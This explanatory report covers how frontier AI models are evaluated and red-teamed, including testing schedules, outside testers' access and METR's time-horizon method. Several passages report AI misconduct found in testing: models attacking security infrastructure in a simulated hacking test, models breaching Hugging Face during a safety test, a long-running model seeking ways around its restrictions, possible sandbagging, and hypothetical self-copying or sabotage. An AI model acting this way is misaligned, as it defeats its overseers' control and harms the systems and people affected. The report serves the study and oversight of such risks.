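# Scaling up AI capability evaluations and red-teaming: current practice and what limits it

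## What capability evaluations and red-teaming are for

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers, governments and independent groups test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or automating AI research itself. Most of this work is either capability evaluation or red-teaming. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do in a structured way. Red-teaming is an attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail, to find weaknesses before others do.

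Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that called for research proposals on AI evaluations in 2025, uses "task" for a single problem and "benchmark" for a standard set of tasks that testers reuse. It uses "evaluation" for the whole process, including the test conditions, grading and reporting. The test conditions can change a score a great deal. A model allowed to run code and work for hours will often solve problems it would fail if it had to answer at once.

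Evaluation and red-teaming overlap in practice. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how the institute has specialists spend time with a model, both to learn what it can do and to get past its safeguards. Sometimes the specialists follow the set steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, and sometimes they start from a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets.

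### Ability, tendency and conduct

A capability evaluation does not show what a model would do of its own accord. Researchers test its tendencies separately, and the two kinds of results can point in opposite directions, as they did for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports the model's hacking ability, its resistance to attacks on its safeguards and its own behaviour separately. Astra's hacking ability made it the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

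OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives figures for the other two. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, which are prompts that coax a model into giving help it should refuse. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. To test tendencies, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulated setting and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. With the cyber safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did, despite its greater ability to do damage.

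An audit of a company's conduct checks whether the developer ran the tests it promised, on time and properly. For example, in October 2024 Anthropic reported on its first year under its safety policy, in its log of changes to that policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Anthropic concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk, but an outside auditor might have judged them differently.

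### Who does the testing

Developers' own teams run the evaluations their companies' policies call for, and they have the fullest access to the models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for the UK government since late 2023, including several before their release. It considers the science not mature enough for an outside evaluator to certify a model as safe. CAISI is the US government's centre for testing AI models and developing standards for them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures the autonomous abilities of AI models. In 2023 it was the first to propose the kind of company safety policy that many developers now have. Commercial firms measure or attack models for a fee, usually as contractors to the developers.

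### Three kinds of capability assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts current practice into three kinds in Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*.

A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one its developer has already judged safe to release, the developer can infer that the new model is safe too. This method is quick and suits models behind the frontier. It is of little use for a model that outperforms all its predecessors, and it can miss a new kind of ability. For example, a model that scores modestly on general benchmarks might still be able to follow laboratory work in a way that no earlier model could.

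A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model can help an attacker past the step that holds them back. For example, if experts believe that novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack hands-on laboratory skill, testers check whether the model can supply that skill. If it can't, the risk stays low even if the model is very good at everything else, provided the experts identified the right bottleneck.

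A threat simulation assessment acts out a large part of the threat. Testers might have novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. An experiment that compares people with and without a model is called an uplift study. It does not depend on a theory about bottlenecks, but it takes a long time and needs enough participants to distinguish a real difference from chance.

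The Forum describes a sequence in which developers move to a more demanding assessment when a simpler one is inconclusive. In practice, they often run several at once.

### The stages of an evaluation

Whatever its kind, an evaluation goes through roughly the same stages.

1. Testers get access to the model. Outside groups depend on the developer for this, and may receive anything from the ordinary public service to a version without safeguards.
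2. They choose tasks or build new ones, starting from a threat model, which is an account of how the harm could come about. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a narrow choice of tasks can mislead.
3. They elicit the model's best performance with prompts, software tools, extra training or larger computing budgets. AISI keeps the tasks for this tuning apart from the tasks for the final test, because otherwise the score could come out too high.
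4. They run the tests. AISI's approach is to start with quick automated ones and to bring in more human effort when the results are surprising or worrying.
5. They grade the results. Some tasks have a built-in check: in a "capture the flag" exercise, the model succeeds if it finds a secret marker in a target computer system. For open-ended answers AISI has another AI model apply an expert's marking scheme, and uses human experts' scores to calibrate it.
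6. They read the transcripts, the full records of what the model did. A low score may come from a refusal or a faulty tool, and a high one from a trick.
7. They report the results and the conditions of the test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, has separate parts on threat modelling, elicitation, outside testing and the possibility that the model underperformed on purpose.
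8. The developer decides whether to release the model, add safeguards, test further or hold it back.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Testers can rule out a danger by showing that a model lacks something the danger requires, but to confirm one they have to show that the model could cause the harm.

It can be easy to rule out a dangerous capability. Guiding a novice through making a virus requires knowing basic virology, so a model that does its best and still fails a basic virology exam cannot do it. Passing the exam shows little, because the model may still fail at the many harder steps. The researcher Luca Righetti, whom Open Philanthropy cites, complained that the tests of the time gave confidence that a model was safe if it failed, but left its danger uncertain if it passed.

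A test that can rule a danger in must therefore contain the hardest steps of the threat, and the model must find and link them without help. Open Philanthropy gives Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, as an example of a test that falls short. Its hardest exercises take people days, but it does not directly test whether a model can discover the most valuable "zero-days", which are security flaws still unknown to the software's makers. To rule a danger in, Open Philanthropy wanted broader and harder tests, serious efforts to push models to their limits, evidence from use after release, and close work with specialists. It added that even this might not be enough.

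It can be hard to rule out that a strong model has crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It chose not to rely on those judgements alone, and published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

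OpenAI moved through this middle ground with Astra in less than a month. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have met those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it discovered and used two zero-days. In expert-led work, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give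 an ordinary account full control.

This is strong evidence, because the model did the dangerous thing itself. Deciding whether the results meet a threshold still takes some judgement. One route to OpenAI's Critical level is the ability to attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and the expert tests OpenAI describes involve a browser and an operating system.

OpenAI could let Astra break real software and then begin reporting the two zero-days to the software's maintainers, but nobody can responsibly let a novice make a real pathogen to see whether a model helps. AISI uses harmless stand-ins where a direct test would be dangerous, and has to establish with specialists that each one is a fair substitute. A finding that a model is dangerous in biology will therefore rest on more inference than the finding about Astra did.

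### What hangs on the results

Evaluations matter because developers have tied decisions to them. The basic form is an if-then commitment, in which a developer commits to doing Y if the model can do X. Open Philanthropy points out that these commitments are attractive because people can agree on them while disagreeing about how fast AI will advance. Those who expect slow progress give up little, since the condition may not arise for years.

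Developers set out such commitments in safety frameworks, published policies that link measured capabilities to required safeguards. California law now requires large developers to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine define capability thresholds, the levels of ability that call for new safeguards. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. Only seven include an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities. This is a serious omission in the other five, because a weak test can make a dangerous model appear to fall below the threshold.

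OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as an ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Because of this rule, OpenAI responded to the August finding by pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI released the model on September 3, at first limiting its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. The company itself decided both that Astra had crossed the threshold and that the new safeguards were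 sufficient.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels, so that Google is warned before a model reaches one of those levels between assessments. Google also has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may consider whether other public models already have similar abilities and few safeguards, in which case releasing its own model would add little risk.

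Competition has also led Anthropic to weaken its if-then commitments. Under an earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. The current edition (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers do not. Anthropic argues that a careful developer who pauses while others continue may leave the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace.

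The same document shows how hard it can be to turn a threshold into a test. One of Anthropic's thresholds is reached when its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. No benchmark measures this directly, and the company acknowledges that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations would establish whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### The 2025 diagnosis

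By early 2025, Open Philanthropy was worried that evaluations were not mature enough for the role governments and companies were giving them. It had paid for benchmarks that the British and American government institutes used to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. It offered grants, typically $200,000 to $5 million, for work on three problems.

The tests were inadequate because some benchmarks were already close to saturation, with scores too high to tell models apart, and others covered only a precursor of the real danger. Open Philanthropy asked for tasks that would challenge the world's best experts and take them days or longer. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench a year and a half later, which suggests that the complaint was justified.

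The science was immature. An evaluation measured a model on one day, and nobody could confidently predict how much new tools or further training would improve it. *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements*, which Open Philanthropy cites, found a gain of 26 percentage points from giving GPT-4 additional training, but no statistically significant gain from improving the software that let it work as an agent. Without a way to predict such gains, testers cannot tell how long a reassuring result will stay true.

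One reason to want outside testers is that developers have an incentive to play down the risks of their own models. But outside testers had little time with the models and limited means of examining them. Open Philanthropy expected this to get worse as developers tightened security to protect their models from theft. It hoped for methods that would let a developer prove how a model had performed on an outsider's test without handing the model over, but thought these would need significant breakthroughs.

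## When frontier models are tested, and for how long

How far anyone can rely on an evaluation depends on how much time testers had and how soon they repeat it. Developers set their own schedules in their safety frameworks. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 contain rules on when or how often to evaluate models, while those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA have none.

### What triggers a new evaluation

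The first frameworks tied testing mainly to training compute. Models tend to improve with more compute, so old results may no longer hold after a large increase. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for a new evaluation after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which also counts gains from better training methods, and at least every three months. OpenAI's December 2023 framework set the trigger at a twofold increase. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the training that follows the main run.

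Compute is only a rough guide to a model's capabilities. In its first year, AISI considered using it to identify the systems most worth testing, but acknowledged that this could miss some.

Anthropic also wanted a safety margin. Its evaluations were supposed to show that a model would stay below the danger threshold even with six times the effective compute, so that a reassuring result would stay valid until the next round, due at four times. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not make such predictions with confidence, and that in one area of risk it had used observation and rough estimates instead. It also extended the three-month limit, which it had just overrun, to six months, saying that a tight schedule led to rushed work that might understate a model's abilities.

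The current frameworks rely more on judgement. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly released models, and any internal ones that it judges to pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research. Two events call for a separate analysis between reports:

- Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public.
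- Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those models. It then has 30 days to publish.

The 30 days run from Anthropic's determination. Staff may have started using the model well before that.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) ties testing to deployment. It covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, as well as AI agents for internal use only if they substantially advance the frontier. An older model needs a new evaluation if an update makes it unexpectedly stronger, or if OpenAI significantly changes how it can be used, for example by letting customers fine-tune it. OpenAI tests a model during development only if the company's forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases.

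All models covered by OpenAI's rules go through automated tests. Slower work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, follows only if the advisory group wants more evidence.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet European and Californian rules. Under this framework, too, OpenAI evaluates models before deployment, while it "may" assess risks at other points in a model's life.

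Google DeepMind made a similar change in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, published in February 2025, when it dropped its compute figures and said it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly". Version 3.1 of the framework (2026) requires a full assessment before a new frontier model is first deployed externally, with a possible exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a small group of trusted testers.

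Google DeepMind starts with a simpler check for later versions of the same model. After a round of post-training, which refines a model once its main training is over, the company compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed, using characteristics such as size and scores on general benchmarks. It runs a full assessment only if the new version is meaningfully stronger and the difference could undermine the case that the model is safe enough.

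There are good reasons for this change. A developer can make a model more dangerous without much more training compute, for instance by giving it better tools. A fixed rule can also require a full round of tests on a model that has barely changed. But fixed rules are easier to enforce. An auditor with the training records could establish whether a company had skipped the tests required after a fourfold increase in compute, but would find it much harder to show that the company should have considered a model "significantly more capable" and did not.

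### How long outside testers get

In 2025, two outside testers had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By July 2026, some testers were reporting a sharp drop in the time they had before a release, in some cases from weeks to days, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Axios did not give the number of testers or name the models, so the report gives only a rough idea of how much testing time has fallen.

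The number of days can also overstate the time available for testing. Axios found that outside researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that its usage is capped. They can reach the cap long before the testing period ends.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, gives 20 business days as a guide to adequate time for most evaluations. A window of less than a week is at most a quarter of that.

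Testers may need only hours to run a set of automated questions, but an uplift study can take months. The AI Security Institute wants enough time to evaluate a model rigorously, check the quality of the results and report to the developer before release. A developer can hardly act on a report that arrives on release day. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to consider how dangerous the capability being tested is, how much larger the new model will be and whether they could reverse the release. They can withdraw a model from their own servers, but not from people who have downloaded it.

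A four-week test (20 business days) would take up a little under half the average time between Anthropic's recent frontier models. The company went from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to Mythos Preview and then to Mythos 5 in June, or about one new model every two months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about twelve weeks after METR published its findings on Mythos 5.

Outside testers would have time for a four-week test if they got access early enough. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. An outside group given the model at the same time as Anthropic's staff could have tested it for the full 20 business days and still reported before the announcement.

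Developers have some reasons not to do this. They often keep changing a model during those weeks, and a result for an early version applies to the final one only if the two are similar enough. Waiting is also expensive for companies racing to release new models. OpenAI, for example, reported great cost and delays to its research when it tightened the security of its testing and training systems in the summer of 2026. Companies can also learn things from limited use that they would not learn from a longer test.

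If the model tested is unfinished, the final version needs a second, shorter test, but that doesn't justify excluding outsiders from the first test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, gave Axios another explanation for short testing windows. Companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side" and can't easily demand more time.

### One evaluation from start to finish

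METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 with little time and few suitable tasks, and called the evaluation preliminary. It used the model through an API, which lets software send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

METR wanted a quick upper bound on the model's capability. Only tasks that the model fails can provide one, so METR chose 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some on research and development.

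Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. In a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

These failures were not enough to establish an upper bound. METR concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks that were ready for real evaluations before capability tests alone could establish one.

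METR still had to judge whether Mythos 5 could automate AI research, so it turned to other evidence. It had tracked the progress of earlier models, partly through its own *Frontier Risk Report*, and the new results were consistent with Mythos 5 being roughly on that trend. Anthropic also shared a small amount of information about the model's capabilities, which supported this. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks".

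This is a reasonable conclusion, but it is weaker than an upper bound. An argument from the trend depends on progress staying smooth, and one purpose of testing a new model is to find out whether it has jumped ahead. The tasks could have shown that Mythos 5 was no better than its predecessor, but they were less suited to distinguishing a model slightly above the trend from one far above it, because both might solve most of METR's tasks. Anthropic's information could help make that distinction, but it came from the company whose model was being tested.

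The mistakes in the open-ended task are more direct evidence. Weeks-long research projects require many decisions about what to measure and which information matters, and Mythos 5 made some of these decisions badly. But a single task cannot show how often the model would make such mistakes, or whether a better set-up would prevent them.

METR wrote that a more confident assessment would take more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. With another month and the same 38 tasks, METR could have measured the model's success rate more precisely, but it would still have lacked tasks that were too hard for the model.

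### Harm before release

Much of the testing described so far takes place shortly before a model's release. This makes sense if the main danger is that members of the public will misuse it. A model can also do harm before then, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued in January of that year. METR gave three ways in which this could happen:

- Someone steals the model. A test just before release does little about this, because the thief may already have a copy.
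- Employees misuse it. A test that takes place after staff have started using the model comes too late to prevent this.
- The model pursues goals that nobody intended. It might sabotage research or copy itself to computers outside the company's control, and it could do so while still in training.

The right time to test a model depends on the danger. To prevent misuse by employees, a company has to test the model before giving staff general access. To guard against misbehavior during training, the company has to test and monitor unfinished versions. Preventing theft is mainly a matter of security, but the company needs early tests to know how much security the model requires.

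In 2025 some developers were missing even the second of these deadlines. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) records whether companies said outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. One company said the tests for hacking, scheming and situational awareness came before, while another said outside testers finished only afterwards.

The argument looked less speculative by the summer of 2026 than it had in January 2025. During a safety test in July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wrote that external deployment was "no longer the important barrier for harm". He expected a capable model with bad goals to do damage during training or internal tests.

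OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also describes behaviour that the company's own evaluations had missed. OpenAI had trained a model to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models tended to stop when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways around its restrictions. Staff discovered this during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access.

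This episode supports testing before internal use, since the model was already in use when the failures appeared. It also supports OpenAI's view that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. A longer test of the old kind might still have missed the problem, because the tests did not match the length and conditions of real work. OpenAI concluded that it should combine tests with limited, closely monitored use. This is a good reason to introduce a model gradually, but it does not justify skipping tests that could be run beforehand.

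AISI, the British government's testing institute, had taken up the same concern by October 2026. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, especially because risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The institute set out to develop better practices with the companies rather than impose requirements. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists controls on training and internal deployment among the gaps in regulation.

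OpenAI has changed its practice more than its formal framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and it monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

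Most of the framework that OpenAI is now revising dates from December 2023, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company had not been monitoring the model behind the breach because it had underestimated what the model could do. Any schedule that depends on a developer's forecasts has this weakness, since the models that most need early testing may be the ones whose abilities the developer failed to foresee.

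As a further step, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, as already used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats safety cases as a long-term aim because new abilities can emerge as models grow and are hard to analyse in advance. It has also begun to let outside groups carry out embedded assessments, which could follow a model's development more continuously than a pre-release test.

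Testing during development has drawbacks. An unfinished model changes from week to week, so a developer has to repeat tests or choose which versions to test. The tests can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face breach showed, so a company that runs them earlier also needs a secure test environment earlier. Models still need testing before release, because a model that can help make a biological weapon poses a different risk when millions of people can use it than when only a few hundred employees can. The safeguards that will protect the public also may not be ready until the end of development.

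### An illustration: how long the strongest model goes untested

If a company's staff start using a new, stronger model every *T* days, and testers finish evaluating each one *D* days after staff start using it, then the strongest model in use has no finished evaluation for *D*/*T* of the time. If *D* is at least *T*, that is 100% of the time, because staff are always using a stronger model by the time testers finish evaluating the last one.

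The table uses a 60-day interval, close to Anthropic's pace in the first half of 2026, and a hypothetical 30-day interval. The figures are illustrative and do not measure any company's record.

| Evaluation finished after | New model every 60 days | New model every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 12% | 23% |
| 28 days (20 business days) | 47% | 93% |
| 42 days (six weeks) | 70% | 100% |

In the last row, staff use a model for six weeks while testers work towards its release date. The test is on time for the public, because nobody outside the company uses the model before the test is complete. Inside the company, the strongest model would lack a finished evaluation 70% of the time, even at the slower pace. The calculation ignores partial results, from which the company may already have learned a good deal.

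A longer test increases the share if staff start using the model on the same day as before. The company can avoid this by testing an earlier version or by keeping staff from using the model until the test is over. Keeping staff off the model for a 28-day test would reduce the share to zero, but the company's researchers would have to wait four weeks for every new model. A compromise would be to run a one-week test first, then allow only limited use until the longer test is complete.

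The same calculation applies to how much of the time the public has an analysis of the strongest model. Suppose Anthropic recognised on the first day of internal use that each new model posed significantly greater risks, and published its analysis 30 days later, as its policy allows. If a new model came into use every 60 days, outsiders would lack an analysis of the strongest model half of the time. If one came into use every 30 days, they would never have a model's analysis before its successor was in use.

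## Making tests hard and realistic enough

METR could not put an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities, mainly because it had too few tasks that the model failed. Such tasks are slow and expensive to make, and in 2026 they have become too easy for models within months.

### How testers build a task suite

Testers start from a threat model and identify the skills the threat requires. METR studies whether AI systems could automate AI research or act on their own, so most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

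METR sets strict requirements for tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each task must be self-contained, state clearly what counts as success, and produce a result that a computer can grade. It must also be a single piece of work. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could divide them up. Debugging a complex system is a better example of a long task, because each repair can reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

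METR estimates how hard a task is by paying skilled people to do it and timing them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If one person takes four hours and another takes nine, the task counts as six hours long. These people know little about the project beforehand, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for a professional doing similar work in a familiar job, and closer to what a new hire would need.

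Testers also have to find faulty tasks. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it removed or changed 40% of the original 170 tasks (15 removed, 53 changed), according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. These tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work.

For short exam questions, most of the expert time goes into writing and checking. For long tasks, most of it goes into the human baselines, because each one requires a skilled person to work for the full length of the task. Open-ended tasks also take a lot of expert time to grade, since an expert has to read and judge every answer from every model.

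### How a time horizon works

A score of 70% means little to anyone who doesn't know the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed expressing a model's ability as a length of human work instead. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. It does not measure how long the model takes, which is usually several times less, or how long the model can run unattended.

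METR tests a model by connecting it to a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. This process usually takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs should take only about a day, but software breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check suspicious successes for cheating. The two outside testers who had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not have completed this process before the release.

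METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. One way to write it is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. METR fits *h* and *k* to the model's record of successes and failures. The table shows an imaginary model with a horizon of four hours and *k* = 1.

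| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

This model has an 80% horizon of one hour, a quarter of its four-hour 50% horizon. With a flatter curve (*k* = 0.5), the 50% horizon would be the same, but the 80% horizon would drop to 15 minutes.

Since the curve has only two parameters, the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026) on the method's limits, points out that getting better at very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the new successes flatten the whole curve. Failures on very easy tasks flatten it too. Alexander Barry, who examined the choice of curve for METR (2026), found that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

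### Version 1.1 and its saturation

METR's January 2026 revision added 73 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. The table compares the two versions, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of at least eight hours | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| 50% horizon of GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
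| 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8–21.1) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The additional long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured how long humans take on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26.

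Progress also looked faster with the new tasks, because the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

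METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the larger suite, version 1.1, as "now nearly saturated". In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The logistic formula shows why the interval becomes so wide. Suppose a model solves 80% of eight-hour tasks and the suite has few longer ones. Its 50% horizon then depends on how steeply the curve falls beyond the data. The horizon would be 16 hours if *k* is 2, 32 hours if *k* is 1 and 128 hours if *k* is 0.5. Only results on longer tasks can show which *k* is right. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

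### The November 2026 update

METR published results from a harder set of tests on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. They added more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

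The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between the version 1.1 doubling times for models since 2023 and since 2024.

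A comparison with Opus 4.5 gives a similar pace. If a work week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon is about 7.5 times the 5.3 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.5. That is nearly three doublings in the about nine months between the two releases. The figures come from different sets of tasks, so this is only a rough check.

This growth surprised even people close to the work. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of exceeding about 40 hours. By early March Cotra already considered this forecast much too conservative. Astra, released in September, had a horizon of about 40 hours.

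The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. They fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Developers can train a model on coding and maths problems by automatically rewarding correct answers. This is harder for a skill like choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. A one-week time horizon on software tasks therefore does not mean that a model can do a week of any given researcher's work.

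### Errors in the human times

Time horizons are calculated from how long tasks take humans, and for most of the long tasks in version 1.1, those times are estimated rather than measured. If every human time in the suite were double its true value, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same.

An error in the time estimates for only the long tasks would also change the trend. Suppose horizons seem to rise from one hour to 16 hours over 16 months, doubling every four months. If the longest tasks really take people half as long as METR estimated, the horizon has reached only eight hours. It has then doubled three times instead of four, or once every 5.3 months.

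Random errors in the listed task lengths make the fitted curve of success against length too flat, because some tasks listed as long are really short and easy, and some listed as short are really long. This can lower the 80% horizon even if the 50% horizon hardly moves. Barry's note for METR also describes the uncertainty in the human times as substantial.

Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, tasks of the same length would differ in difficulty. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An outside reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, takes this variation into account. METR's curve gives the success rate for a task of typical difficulty for its length, but estimating how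 often a model will succeed on a randomly chosen task requires averaging over easy and hard ones. When the success rate on a typical task is 80%, hard tasks can lower the average much more than easy ones can raise it.

According to this analysis, METR's published 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Forecasts of when models will reach a given ability shift by at most about a year, because the correction lowers the whole trend but barely changes its slope. The analyst did not have all the raw data and had to treat the human completion times as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger than the reanalysis shows, possibly much larger.

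### Why hard tasks are scarce

Better measurements of how long tasks take people would require a lot of skilled labour. If METR wanted 40 new tasks of 40 hours each and had three people complete every one, the work would take 4,800 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's full-time work. The baselines would cost $720,000 at $150 an hour, a rate METR once paid programmers according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Failed attempts would cost extra but would not count towards the average, since METR uses only successful times. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a model with a 40-hour horizon at the start of the project would have a successor with an 80-hour horizon within four months.

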